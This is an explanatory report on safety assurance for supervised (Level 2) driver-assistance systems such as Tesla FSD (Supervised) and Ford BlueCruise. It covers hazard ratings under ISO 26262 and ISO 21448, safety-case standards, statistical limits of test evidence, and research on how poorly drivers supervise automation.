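# Safety assurance of supervised driver-assistance systems: driver monitoring, failure prediction and the driver's responsibility

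## What does it mean to assure a car that drives itself only under supervision?

A supervised driver-assistance system uses sensors and software to steer a car and control its speed at the same time, while the person in the driver's seat watches the road and corrects the system's errors. Engineers call this a Level 2 system, and it is also known as partial automation or supervised driving. Assuring such a system means giving sound reasons, both before it is sold and once it is on the road, to believe that the car and driver together are acceptably safe. This is difficult mostly because the manufacturer builds only the car.

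### An ordinary trip

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is one of the more capable driver-assistance systems on sale. The driver picks a destination and switches the system on. The car then follows the route through city streets and along highways, changes lanes and parks itself at the end, according to Tesla's *The Future of Transport*, which adds that none of this makes the vehicle autonomous. In the European version, sensors check whether the driver's eyes are on the road and whether their hands are free to grab the wheel, according to RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority. The driver may not read a newspaper. A driver who keeps looking away gets a series of warning signals and eventually loses use of the system temporarily.

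For most of the trip, the driver's share of the work looks like doing nothing. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, says in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) that the driver constantly supervises the surroundings, detects and responds to hazards, and takes over when the automation fails. The driver can't wait for an alarm, because a Level 2 system has no obligation to warn anyone of a problem, as the safety engineer Phil Koopman points out in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*. When approaching a red light, the driver therefore has to judge from the car's motion alone whether it is going to brake, and has to recognize that it isn't while there is still room to stop.

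### The levels, and the line that matters

The six numbered levels of driving automation come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard vocabulary of a large engineers' association.

| Level | Name | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Warns, or helps for a moment | Drives |
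| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers or controls speed | Drives and supervises |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Steers and controls speed | Supervises constantly |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Drives under limited conditions | Drives when the system asks |
| 4 | High driving automation | Drives under limited conditions | Need not take over |
| 5 | Full driving automation | Drives under all conditions | Need not take over |

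The important distinction for safety is between Level 2, where the person must notice that something is wrong, and Level 3, where the car must. At Level 3 the person's duty begins with a request from the car, in the words of a chart from SAE International (2022): "When the feature requests, you must drive". *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (ISO/SAE International, 2021), the international version of the standard, calls the person in a Level 3 car a "fallback-ready user" and covers what happens if that user does not respond. The car may, for instance, stop in its lane.

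Some details of the scheme are often misunderstood. A level applies to the feature running at a given moment, so one car can be at Level 2 on the highway and Level 0 in the driveway. The level also reflects the role the designers intended for the person, whatever the person actually does. In SAE International's example, a driver who neglects to watch the road with cruise control on still has the role of driver. Automatic emergency braking, a separate function that brakes when it predicts an imminent collision, falls outside the levels because it acts only for a moment. On the Ford that the NTSB examined, a driver could switch emergency braking off and keep using the Level 2 system.

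Because a car's level depends on its maker's intent, Koopman concludes that a car could cross the United States without a single correction and still be Level 2, provided its maker designed it for a human supervisor. The label therefore shows a buyer who is supposed to watch, and gives the maker someone to blame after a crash, but it doesn't show how good the software is.

### What is on sale in 2026

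Tesla's system covers the most varied roads and has spread quickly. Tesla said on a slide at a computer-vision conference in 2026 that 1.3 million cars worldwide were running it, according to EVwire's *Here are all the countries where Tesla is seeking FSD Supervised*. In May 2026 Tesla listed its markets as the United States, Canada, Mexico, Puerto Rico, China, Australia, New Zealand, South Korea, the Netherlands and Lithuania, according to Engadget's *Tesla brings Full Self-Driving to China*. China's place on the list is somewhat doubtful, because many owners there could not find the feature in their cars, according to AutoUA's *Tesla lists FSD in China but full rollout remains on hold*.

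In Europe the product is called Tesla Assisted Driving. As of 20 November 2026, Tesla Mag counted eleven European countries that allowed it, starting with the Netherlands in April (*FSD en Europe et en France*, 2026). Italy became the twelfth at about the same time, while Germany, France and Spain had not approved it (unwire.hk, *意大利成歐盟第 12 國放行 Tesla 輔助駕駛 德法西仍未批*, 2026). A vote on approving it across the European Union may follow on 15 December, if the draft agenda described in Faisal's *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* (2026) does not change.

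What the driver must do varies by country. RDW explains that its April approval lets drivers take their hands off the wheel as long as their hands are ready. Italy's transport ministry wants hands on the wheel at all times, unwire.hk reported. In November RDW approved stricter terms, including hands on the wheel above 130 km/h, according to UA.News' *Italy preliminarily approves Tesla driver assistance system*, which cites the trade site Electrek. RDW also warns that the American and European versions run different software and should not be treated as comparable. The system's record on American roads is therefore weak evidence about the version Dutch drivers use.

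Ford's BlueCruise is a narrower product. It combines adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and a distance to the car in front, with lane centring. On the 2022 Mustang Mach-E, the model in the NTSB's report, drivers could take their hands off the wheel only at up to 80 mph on "Blue Zones", limited-access highways for which the car carries detailed maps. Elsewhere the car offered a version that required hands on the wheel. RDW notes that Ford also holds a European approval for hands-off use on motorways.

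General Motors sells Super Cruise, a hands-free system for mapped roads, mainly highways, in the United States and Canada. In China, Huawei supplies several carmakers with a supervised system, Qiankun ADS, for motorways and city streets. According to Dagens PS's *Rattlöst i Rom*, Mercedes-Benz's rival to Tesla's address-to-address driving, MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO, is already available in China, won approval in Germany in November 2026 and should reach German and American customers in the first half of 2027.

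### The vocabulary of failure

Each of these products has an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its engineers designed it for. For hands-free BlueCruise, these conditions include a Blue Zone, visible lane markings on both sides and a speed of no more than 80 mph. The car enforces that limit by switching to hands-on mode when the driver accelerates past it. Other boundaries are vaguer. Koopman asks how faded lane markings can be before a camera can no longer follow them, and how a driver could know. He concludes that the car should enforce its own domain. This seems right, since only the car has access to what its camera can detect.

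A takeover is the driver's resumption of steering or speed control, whether or not the car asked for it. A disengagement is the switching off of the system, by itself or by the driver. The two often coincide, but they need not. BlueCruise lets the driver steer a little within the lane and stays on, which is a takeover without a disengagement. The reverse is more worrying: the system drops out and nobody has yet taken the wheel. (Accident investigators also write of a driver's "disengagement" when they mean wandering attention. Inattentive is the clearer word for that.)

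A silent failure is a system error that comes with no warning to the driver. One can occur with BlueCruise on the 2022 Mach-E because, above 65 mph, its cruise control does not slow down for a stationary vehicle that the sensors have never detected moving. The car holds its speed toward the obstacle, and unless a separate collision warning sounds, the driver has to notice the obstacle unaided. Ford told the NTSB that it chose this design because the sensors may mistake a distant sign or overpass for a stopped car, and braking suddenly for no reason endangers the traffic behind. The owner's manual says that cruise control is not a collision-avoidance system, but it does not mention the 65 mph threshold. Ford also told the NTSB that, at highway speed at night, it would not expect the current generation of emergency braking to detect a stopped car with enough confidence to react.

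In February 2024 a Mach-E in hands-free mode struck a stationary Honda at 74.7 mph on a highway in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. The NTSB found no sign that the driver or the car braked or steered before the impact. The cruise control had not malfunctioned in the ordinary sense, since it was designed not to respond to stopped cars at that speed. For safety purposes, "system error" therefore has to include any behaviour that leads to a crash unless the driver steps in, even if the software met its specification.

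### Software, driver, and the checks between them

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument for a brake or an airbag is about a piece of equipment, but a Level 2 system is meant to be used with a driver supervising it, so its safety case has to cover the software, the driver, and how each checks the other.

The maker has to show how rarely the software makes dangerous errors and what kinds of errors it makes. Koopman distinguishes limitations, which a driver can understand and plan for, from misbehaviours. A car that ignores all traffic lights has a limitation, and any driver soon learns to handle the lights. He considers a car that stops at most lights, but not all, arguably more dangerous. A sudden swerve is a misbehaviour that an ordinary person may be unable to correct, and Koopman would class it as a design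 defect however attentive the driver was.

The driver is the part of the system that nobody can test before delivery. Buyers differ, they lend the car to friends, and rental customers may have had no instruction at all. Drivers also need time to react. Koopman estimates that the time between when a person could perceive a problem and when they start to respond is a fraction of a second in the best case, and tens of seconds when the situation calls for thought. Drivers take even longer when they expect the car to handle the situation. Koopman doubts that any driver would be ready to brake at a stop sign if the car had stopped correctly at the previous 999.

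The car and the driver check each other. The car uses a driver monitoring system, which consists of sensors and software that judge whether the driver is attentive and issue warnings if not. The Mach-E monitors the driver with a camera on the steering column and gives the first alert after the driver has looked away for five continuous seconds. At 75 mph, the car covers about 550 feet in that time. The driver checks the car by watching the road and the instrument panel, where BlueCruise shows different icons for its hands-free and hands-on modes. These checks need evidence of their own because safety judgments can depend on them. RDW, for example, judges Tesla's system safer than other driver-assistance systems because the system monitors the driver continuously and strictly, but RDW's public explanation gives no figures for the comparison.

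### Why better software can mean more crashes

A simple relation connects the software to the driver. Call a system error dangerous if it ends in a crash unless the driver corrects it. Then:

**crashes per mile = dangerous system errors per mile × the share of those errors that the driver fails to catch**

Suppose, using invented figures, that a system makes one dangerous error every 1,000 miles and its driver misses 1 error in 1,000. If every missed error causes a crash, there is one crash per million miles. Engineers then improve the system so that it makes one dangerous error every 10,000 miles, but the driver has grown used to its good behaviour and now misses 1 error in 50. The crash rate doubles to one per 500,000 miles.

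| Invented case | Dangerous errors | Share missed | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 1 per 1,000 miles | 1 in 1,000 | 1 per 1,000,000 miles |
| Ten times better, driver watches less | 1 per 10,000 miles | 1 in 50 | 1 per 500,000 miles |
| Ten times better, driver watches as before | 1 per 10,000 miles | 1 in 1,000 | 1 per 10,000,000 miles |

The better system crashes twice as often, because errors fell tenfold while the share the driver missed rose twentyfold. The two systems would crash equally often if the driver of the better one missed 1 in 100 errors. If the driver had stayed as watchful as before, crashes would have fallen tenfold. Whether real drivers become this much less watchful is an empirical question.

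The driver in the second row would have little chance of discovering the problem either. At 10,000 miles a year, this driver encounters one dangerous error a year and fails to catch one in fifty, so the average wait for a crash is fifty years. Most owners would experience nothing worse than an occasional scare for as long as they kept the car, and would sincerely recommend it to their friends. But a million such cars would have 20,000 crashes a year, compared with 10,000 with the original system.

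The relation omits crashes that other people cause, such as a truck rear-ending a car that was driving correctly. It also omits the driver's own errors, such as taking the wheel when the system was right or setting too high a speed. In the second crash that the NTSB investigated, in Philadelphia in March 2024, the Ford was traveling at about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. Nor can the relation show whether car and driver together do better than the same driver alone, because that requires a separate count of the crashes people have without assistance.

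Errors that no driver could correct in time need a separate term, because their missed share is always 1. Suppose that 1 in 200 of the better system's dangerous errors is a swerve too sudden for anyone to counter (this figure is also invented). Those errors alone would cause one crash per two million miles, and closer supervision would not reduce them.

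## How do engineers argue that such a system is safe before it is sold?

A carmaker's safety argument for a Level 2 system draws on several standards. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a dead sensor or a software crash, while ISO 21448 covers harm that happens when everything works as built. ISO/PAS 8800 adds requirements for machine learning, and UL 4600 describes what a safety case should contain. The following example shows how they fit together for lane centring on a highway, with adaptive cruise control managing the speed.

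### Rating a steering fault

Under ISO 26262, engineers start with a hazard analysis. They list what the function does, ask how each part could go wrong, and rate the consequences. Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018) did this for a generic system in *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, written for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator.

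One hazard analysis divided lane centring into 24 functions, such as detecting the left lane marking or calculating how hard to steer. For each function, it considered seven kinds of failure: the function stops, does too much, does too little, works intermittently, acts in the wrong direction, acts when it shouldn't, or gets stuck. This produced a list of 153 malfunctions, of which 113 could endanger the vehicle. These dangers fall into five hazards, including too little steering, too much steering, and a faulty transfer of control between car and driver.

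Engineers then rate each hazard, in a particular driving situation, on three scales.

| Scale | What engineers estimate | Lowest class | Highest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | How badly a crash would hurt people | S0: no injuries | S3: fatal, or survival uncertain |
| Exposure | How often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous | E0: incredible | E4: high probability |
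| Controllability | How easily the people involved could avoid harm by reacting in time | C0: controllable in general | C3: difficult or impossible to control |

The three ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A to D, with requirements for design and testing getting stricter toward D. Hazards below A are labelled QM, for "quality management", and need only ordinary quality processes.

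ISO 26262 gives the combinations in a lookup table, but the table follows a simple pattern. Leaving aside the zero classes, add up the three class numbers:

**S + E + C = 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and 6 or less gives QM.**

A car that steers too little at highway speed could hit something solid beside the road. The crash could kill someone (S3), and cars spend a lot of time at highway speed (E4). If the driver can't correct the error (C3), the three numbers add up to 10 and the hazard gets the strictest level, D. If the driver can correct it easily (C1), they add up to 8 and the level is B. Overestimating controllability by one class therefore lowers the requirement by one level, just as underestimating the severity of injuries by one class would.

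The driver's attention greatly affects the hazard ratings of a Level 2 system. Becker and colleagues rated the system twice, once for a design that keeps the driver engaged and once for a design that lets the driver's attention wander. Four of the five hazards went from B to D, although the steering and the road were the same. The fifth, too much steering, was rated D even with an engaged driver, presumably because a sudden swerve leaves little time to react.

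Engineers at the chipmaker Qualcomm give a more recent example in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026). A hands-off feature mistakes an ordinary road for the motorway beside it and offers to take over the steering, and the driver accepts. The engineers rate this S2, E2 and C2, which adds up to 6 and therefore gives QM. They justify the rating by saying that the driver is responsible for activating the feature only where it is safe.

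That C2 rating seems to overestimate the driver's ability to control the situation. The driver has just accepted the car's offer and may not know that the car is wrong about the road, as Abbaspour and colleagues acknowledge when they discuss hands-off driving. With C3, the sum would be 7, and the feature would need to meet ASIL A.

### Harm without a fault

ISO 26262 is of little use when nothing malfunctions. In the San Antonio crash, the Ford was travelling at highway speed and its cruise control did not respond to a stationary car, which was how the system was specified to behave. ISO 21448 covers this kind of harm under the name "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023) explain in *STEAM & MoSAFE* that the standard deals with two kinds of weakness. Either the engineers specified the wrong behaviour, or they specified the right behaviour but the technology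 does not perform well enough to deliver it.

Glare, for example, can expose inadequate performance. *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (Molloy and McDermid, 2022) notes that cameras do badly in low light and, unlike human eyes, struggle with scenes that are very bright in one place and very dark in another. Suppose a low sun washes out the image of a van stopped ahead. The camera works and the software runs as written, but the system registers the lane as empty. In ISO 21448, the glare is a triggering condition, a circumstance that brings out a weakness already in the design.

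The harm depends on how long the error lasts. If the software misses the van in a single camera frame, the car can compensate by braking slightly harder a moment later. If the software keeps missing the van, the car will hit it unless the driver brakes. Czarnecki and Kuwajima therefore want engineers to specify dangerous patterns of errors over time, because the average detection rate can be the same whether the misses are scattered or consecutive.

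The procedure resembles the one for faults. Engineers identify hazards, search for their causes and compare the remaining risk with an acceptance criterion, such as being no more dangerous than a competent human driver. If the risk is too high, they change the design. A hazard rated QM must still go through this procedure. Abbaspour and colleagues apply the SOTIF analysis to their mistaken-motorway scenario, where a severity rating of S2 and a controllability rating of C2 are enough to require a closer look at the risk.

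ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. The examples here are invented.

| | Hazardous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A low sun hides stopped vehicles from the camera | A dry road with fresh lane markings |
| **Unknown** | A polished tanker reflects the lane lines, and nobody has thought of it | An odd junction that nobody has tested and the car handles well |

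Engineers test the system to shrink the two hazardous areas. When they know about a hazardous scenario, they can improve the detector, add a sensor or exclude the scenario from the operational design domain, then test again until the scenario counts as harmless. To find unknown hazards, they drive long distances and generate unusual situations in simulation.

Engineers cannot measure how many unknown hazards remain; they can only estimate the number from how often new ones turn up. Software updates make the estimate even less reliable because, as Molloy and McDermid note, an over-the-air update can change a car's behaviour overnight.

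### What machine learning adds

A lane detector based on machine learning learns to recognise lane markings from labelled images rather than following rules written in code, so engineers can't check it against a written specification as they would a brake controller. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, therefore extends safety assurance to the training data. Engineers write requirements for the dataset, look for gaps in it, and link each safety requirement to the data that supports it. After release, they monitor the model and must re-approve it after any modification before it goes back into use. According to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), this procedure extends the "V-model" of ISO 26262, in which each stage of design has a matching stage of testing.

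Abbaspour and colleagues use illustrative figures to show the resulting requirements for software that decides whether the car is inside its operational design domain. The software should be right at least 99% of the time and make no more than one false classification in ten hours. If its confidence drops below 0.80, the car should alert the driver and start slowing down within 100 milliseconds. Engineers then compare test results with an overall target, such as one undesired event per million kilometres, and tighten the thresholds if the car misses the target.

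The safety argument is weak where it relies on a confidence threshold, because the threshold only helps if the software's confidence falls when it is wrong. Molloy and McDermid warn that learned models are often overconfident about inputs that were rare in training, and most of the strange situations that worry engineers involve such inputs.

All this evidence has to go into a safety case. UL 4600 is the best-known standard for writing one. Its third edition dates from March 2023, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). Most of the standard is a long list of things to consider, from lightning striking a moving vehicle to black tyre tread on a newly paved black road. Koopman calls these the "Did you think of that?" items in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. An independent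 assessor has to audit the case, but the assessor may work for the developer, and the developer doesn't have to publish anything, according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*.

A larger difficulty for Level 2 systems is that UL 4600, formally titled *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (UL, 2023), was written for vehicles that nobody supervises. It explicitly excludes the driver's vigilance and ability to accept control. The maker of a Level 2 system can use the standard's format and much of its checklist, but will find no guidance there on the driver's role, which is the part of the safety argument specific to Level 2.

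Newer work also focuses mostly on the higher levels. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) treats ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 as insufficient for Levels 3 to 5 and adds UL 4600 and ISO 5083. A Level 2 car may drive the same streets with similar software, and the first two standards seem adequate for it only because a driver is supervising.

### Simulation, tracks and a trial on the highway

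In simulation, engineers take a scenario such as a car cutting in, turn it into adjustable quantities like gap, speed and road wetness, and run it thousands of times. They can include situations that would be too dangerous to stage, although simulated glare may not fool a camera in the way that real glare does. On a test track they get real sensors and real brakes, but far fewer runs. Driving on public roads produces surprises that nobody scripted. (Type approval under UN Regulation 171, the international rule for Level 2 systems, involves separate tests.)

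Besides knowing how the car behaves, engineers need to know whether an ordinary person can correct it. The cheapest method is to ask experts, which RESPONSE 3, an industry code of practice from 2009, allows. *Influence of Expertise on the Judgment of Controllability* (Galaske, Farid and Bengler) compared experts with untrained participants in a driving simulator and found that the experts sampled had no advantage. A better method is to put people in a car and observe what they do.

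*Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic*, by Witt, Raisch and colleagues, describes a BMW study in Phoenix, Arizona. A safety driver in the passenger seat of a modified production car could secretly make it drift out of its lane. Twenty people drove the car on a highway at a recommended 65 to 70 mph. Eight used partial automation several times a month, and twelve had never used it. Each person drove three assisted stretches of about ten minutes. During the first, the car drifted toward the right shoulder and gave an urgent warning. During the third, it drifted without warning, a silent failure.

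Video was missing for two drivers, which left eighteen. They put their hands on the wheel and started to steer between 417 and 1,435 milliseconds after the drift began, and they reacted faster when the car warned them. At 70 mph, a car travels about 147 feet during the slowest reaction. Several drivers let a wheel cross the lane marking, but nobody lost control, and Witt and colleagues conclude that attentive drivers can control both kinds of drift.

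The conclusion seems fair, but the study's design may limit how far it applies. The safety driver triggered a drift only when the participant was attentive and no vehicle was nearby. Some participants steered back so hard that the safety driver helped to stabilize the car, and customers don't have a safety driver. The silent drift also always came second, so participants already knew that the car could wander out of its lane and may well have reacted faster than a surprised driver would.

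### The rule of three

A record of eighteen successes and no failures sounds reassuring, but there is a simple way to work out how much it proves. Let *p* be the true chance of failure in one trial. The chance of getting through *n* independent trials without a failure is:

**(1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small.**

The chance of such a clean record, e^(−*pn*), falls to 5% when *pn* = ln 20, or about 3. After *n* trials without a failure, engineers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate *p* is no higher than about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three.

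For eighteen drivers, the rule gives 3/18, or about 17%, and the exact formula gives 15%. The BMW trial is therefore compatible with about one attentive driver in seven failing to control the drift. An experimenter would need to test about 300 drivers without a failure to show that 99 out of 100 would succeed.

The same calculation explains why nobody uses test driving to prove that a car will rarely kill people. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied it in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The US had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no worse than average. A hundred test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take about twelve and a half years. One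 death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

Collecting enough miles is harder for a Level 2 system because they have to come from ordinary drivers. A trained test driver catching an error is little evidence that a tired commuter would. Strictly speaking, the count also restarts whenever the software changes enough to affect safety. The average American death rate covers all roads, so if the rate is half as high on the highways where the feature works, the requirement doubles to 550 million miles.

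Distance accumulates much faster after a system is sold. A million cars each covering 10,000 miles a year would drive 275 million miles in ten days. Direct evidence about deaths therefore becomes available only once the public is using the system. Before that, engineers have to rely on milder events, which are common enough to count. Abbaspour and colleagues' illustrative target of one undesired event per million kilometres requires about three million kilometres without such an event, which a test fleet can drive. To make a claim about deaths from that result, engineers must also assume how often those events turn into fatal crashes.

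### When one network does the driving

Becker and colleagues could examine 24 functions because a conventional lane-centring system is divided into separate functions. An end-to-end system instead learns to go from camera images to a planned path more or less in one step, so it may have no separate lane detector for engineers to test and no clear place to attach a requirement about lane markings.

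Research on safety cases for such systems is at an early stage. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey from August, finds that the public evidence consists mainly of benchmark scores and that formal guarantees are much less developed. According to the survey, practical systems will probably need runtime protection, meaning separate software that monitors or limits the network's output. *UniSTPA* (2025) includes such a monitor in a hazard analysis for end-to-end driving. The approach is sensible, but the monitor needs its own way of recognizing danger. If it relies on the same camera as the network, glare may cause both to miss a van.

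Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, go further and build a safety case for SimLingo, a vision-language-action model that takes in camera images and spoken-style instructions and produces driving actions and explanations in words. They worry about dangerous instructions, such as telling the car to reverse without checking what is behind it. They go through nine situations, including intersections, overtaking and reversing, and argue separately that the car rejects dangerous instructions and that it carries out safe ones.

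The top claim in this safety case is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use in the context of a driving simulator called CARLA. The work therefore offers a template for writing such arguments, but no evidence about a car on a road. Its two patterns also don't cover a supervising driver who must notice when the model is wrong, which is a notable omission for anyone who wants to use them at Level 2.

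### Counting on the driver

All of these arguments eventually lean on the driver, who appears in the safety case as a kind of backup component.

Engineers can reasonably defend this. Drivers have always had to cope with failures such as burst tyres, and a controllability rating at least makes explicit the assumption that they will cope, so it can be tested. The test results are also fairly encouraging. After the BMW trial, eight of the eighteen participants said the system was responsible for the driving, and four expected it always to warn them early, yet all of them grabbed the wheel when the car drifted. Witt and colleagues report that people in a follow-up study reacted even faster when the car was close to another object. ISO 21448 also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, so a conscientious engineer has to consider drivers who look away.

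Critics reply that the trials assume drivers are paying attention, which is the point in dispute. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says the controllability classes "presuppose an attentive driver", and BMW's safety driver waited until the driver was attentive before triggering a drift. The trial shows that attentive drivers can correct the car, but the safety case also depends on drivers being attentive in the first place. Becker and colleagues cite research in which an inattentive driver began to steer about 0.7 seconds after an alert, and other studies in which attention took around 10 seconds to return to the road. At 70 mph, a car travels 72 feet in 0.7 seconds and more than 1,000 feet in 10 seconds.

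Molloy and McDermid argue that even attentive drivers may not know whether a sensor or a neural network is failing, or why. The UK government's *Understanding human factors in advanced driver assistance systems* adds that the level of automation keeps rising while the driver's responsibility stays the same.

On balance, the critics are more convincing, at least where the safety case relies only on the owner's manual to keep the driver attentive. The natural remedy is a driver monitoring system, and Becker and colleagues reserve the lenient B ratings for designs that ensure the driver stays engaged. But the monitor then becomes a safety component that can itself fail. Becker and colleagues also found that if the car responds to an inattentive driver by switching off its automated steering, there may be a period when nobody is steering.

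The three ISO 26262 ratings don't depend on how often a fault occurs, so a steering error that happens every hundred miles gets the same controllability class as one that happens every hundred thousand. If people watch less carefully as the software improves, which better monitoring may not prevent, the class assigned at the start will overstate how well they can control a fault, and the integrity level based on it will be too low. A maker could check this by repeating the controllability trial with people who have used the system for months. The BMW participants had about half an hour of assisted driving, and Witt and colleagues call for long-term studies of how drivers' behaviour changes.

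## How well can people supervise a car that mostly drives itself?

People supervise a car that mostly drives itself less well than its safety case usually assumes. Most drivers watch the road most of the time with the system on, but they tend to look away for longer than when driving manually. Many grow less careful over the first few weeks, and some watch an obstacle approach and do nothing because they expect the car to deal with it.

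### Why watching is harder than driving

Psychologists studied this problem in control rooms and cockpits long before it reached cars. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described industrial plants where a computer runs the process and a human operator takes over when something goes wrong. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator, who has to handle the hardest situations with skills that have faded from lack of practice. The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that people who controlled a plant manually would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing.

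Citing experiments that Mackworth published in 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can do the monitoring instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Bainbridge argued that failures that unfold within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that engineers shouldn't build a process if they can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

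Not all of this applies to cars. Most owners still drive manually some of the time, so their steering skills probably don't fade much. But a car heading for a stopped vehicle at highway speed is a fast failure in Bainbridge's sense, and a Level 2 system may rely on the driver to respond.

A decade later, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, measured the effect. Forty people used a simple flight simulator on a PC in four half-hour sessions. They kept the aircraft on track and managed its fuel while an automatic routine looked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, for some people and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability caught substantially fewer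 of the missed malfunctions than those whose routine varied.

A plausible explanation is that people check a machine when they have some reason to doubt it, and a machine that always performs the same way gives them none. People detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, regardless of the routine's reliability, but lapsed when other work competed for their attention. Mackworth's vigilance problem, by contrast, arises when people watch something on which little happens. A supervising driver is exposed to both problems, because an empty motorway is dull and a phone competes for attention.

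*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a research review, reports that complacency affects both experts and novices and that simple practice doesn't remove it.

In *Development of a Modular Tool for Safety Assessments of Human-Machine-Interaction*, André Wiggerich of Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute considers a car that slows down by itself before a roundabout. A driver who brakes feels the car respond to the pedal, while a supervising driver relies mostly on sight. The car may also brake earlier or more gently than the driver would, which makes it hard to tell an unfamiliar driving style from a mistake. Wiggerich adds that people make less effort when someone else could act, as bystanders do in an emergency, and suspects that drivers treat the car as someone else who could act.

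### An obstacle in plain view

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested 106 drivers in three experiments on a test track near Gothenburg, Sweden. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) later analysed 76 of those drivers in more detail in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*.

These 76 people sat at the wheel of a Volvo that seemed to drive itself but was controlled by a safety driver in the back seat. For 30 minutes they followed another car at up to 70 km/h. The researchers had told them to supervise continuously and had warned them that the system had limits, such as objects in the lane. Anyone who looked away too long or too often got a reminder. Then the car in front swerved to reveal a garbage bag or an inflatable car about 60 metres ahead, roughly three seconds away. The Volvo neither braked nor gave a warning.

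Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object. They had their eyes on it, and some had their hands on the wheel.

| Group | Drivers | Hit the object |
|---|---|---|
| Had to keep hands on the wheel | 30 | 9 (30%) |
| Could take hands off | 46 | 12 (26%) |
| High trust that the car would cope | 46 | 21 (46%) |
| Medium trust | 4 | 0 |
| Low trust | 26 | 0 |

None of the 21 drivers braked, and about half never began to steer. Trusting and distrustful drivers showed surprise at about the same time, more than seven seconds before reaching the object, which they had first glimpsed as they came over a crest. But the trusting drivers started steering later, at a median of 1.10 seconds before the object, compared with 1.91 seconds for the distrustful drivers. At 70 km/h, that is a difference of about 16 metres.

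Pipkorn and colleagues explain the delay by what drivers expect the car to do. An object ahead appears to grow as the car approaches it, and a driver who expects to do the braking acts once it grows faster than it should. A driver who expects the car to brake tolerates more growth, because the car might still brake, and may realize that it won't only when it is too late to avoid a crash. Of the drivers who crashed, 95% said afterwards that they had expected the car to act, despite the instructions.

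The trust result is weaker than it looks in the table. Drivers rated their trust after the event, so those who had hit the garbage bag had some reason to say they trusted the car. The test track may also have raised the crash rate, since drivers may have suspected that nobody would let them hit anything dangerous. All 76 drivers used automation, so there is no crash rate for manual driving to compare with.

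Still, the experiment provides a rare estimate of the share of dangerous errors that drivers fail to catch. With 76 drivers, the 95% confidence interval around the 28% estimate runs from about 19% to 39%. By comparison, the invented driver who had grown used to a good system missed only 1 error in 50. The average share on real roads is probably much lower than 28%, because the experiment deliberately used a hard case and gave drivers three seconds to respond.

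The result differs from that of BMW's trial in Phoenix, where every driver corrected the drift, probably because the errors were of different kinds. A driver can see and feel a car drifting, but the Volvo's error was a failure to brake. It kept going as it had for half an hour, so its motion gave the driver no cue until it was nearly too late. The crash in San Antonio involved the same kind of error as the Volvo's.

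### Other failures without a warning

Pipkorn and colleagues prefer to call the Volvo's behaviour a system limitation, because the researchers had told drivers about it. They reserve "silent failure" for a system that isn't working as intended. A driver can't tell the two apart, because neither comes with a warning.

In a 2019 experiment by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues, adaptive cruise control stopped working without alerting the driver as the car ahead braked. Its users braked later than drivers with ordinary cruise control, which only holds a set speed. Both groups had their feet off the pedals and faced the same braking car, but only the users of adaptive cruise control had reason to expect the system to brake.

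Simulator studies compare supervised with manual driving. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers met hazards such as a pedestrian approaching the road, by day and after dark. With the system on, they made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later and left a shorter time to collision, which is the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In manual driving, most of them acted before the hazard forced them to. The researchers found no consistent difference in how soon drivers first looked at the hazards, so the delay seems to have come mostly between seeing and acting, as on the Volvo track.

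Louw, Kuo and colleagues (2019), in *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers' responses and glance patterns*, made the automation fail without warning in a simulator. They found that a visual task unrelated to driving changed both how drivers responded and where they looked.

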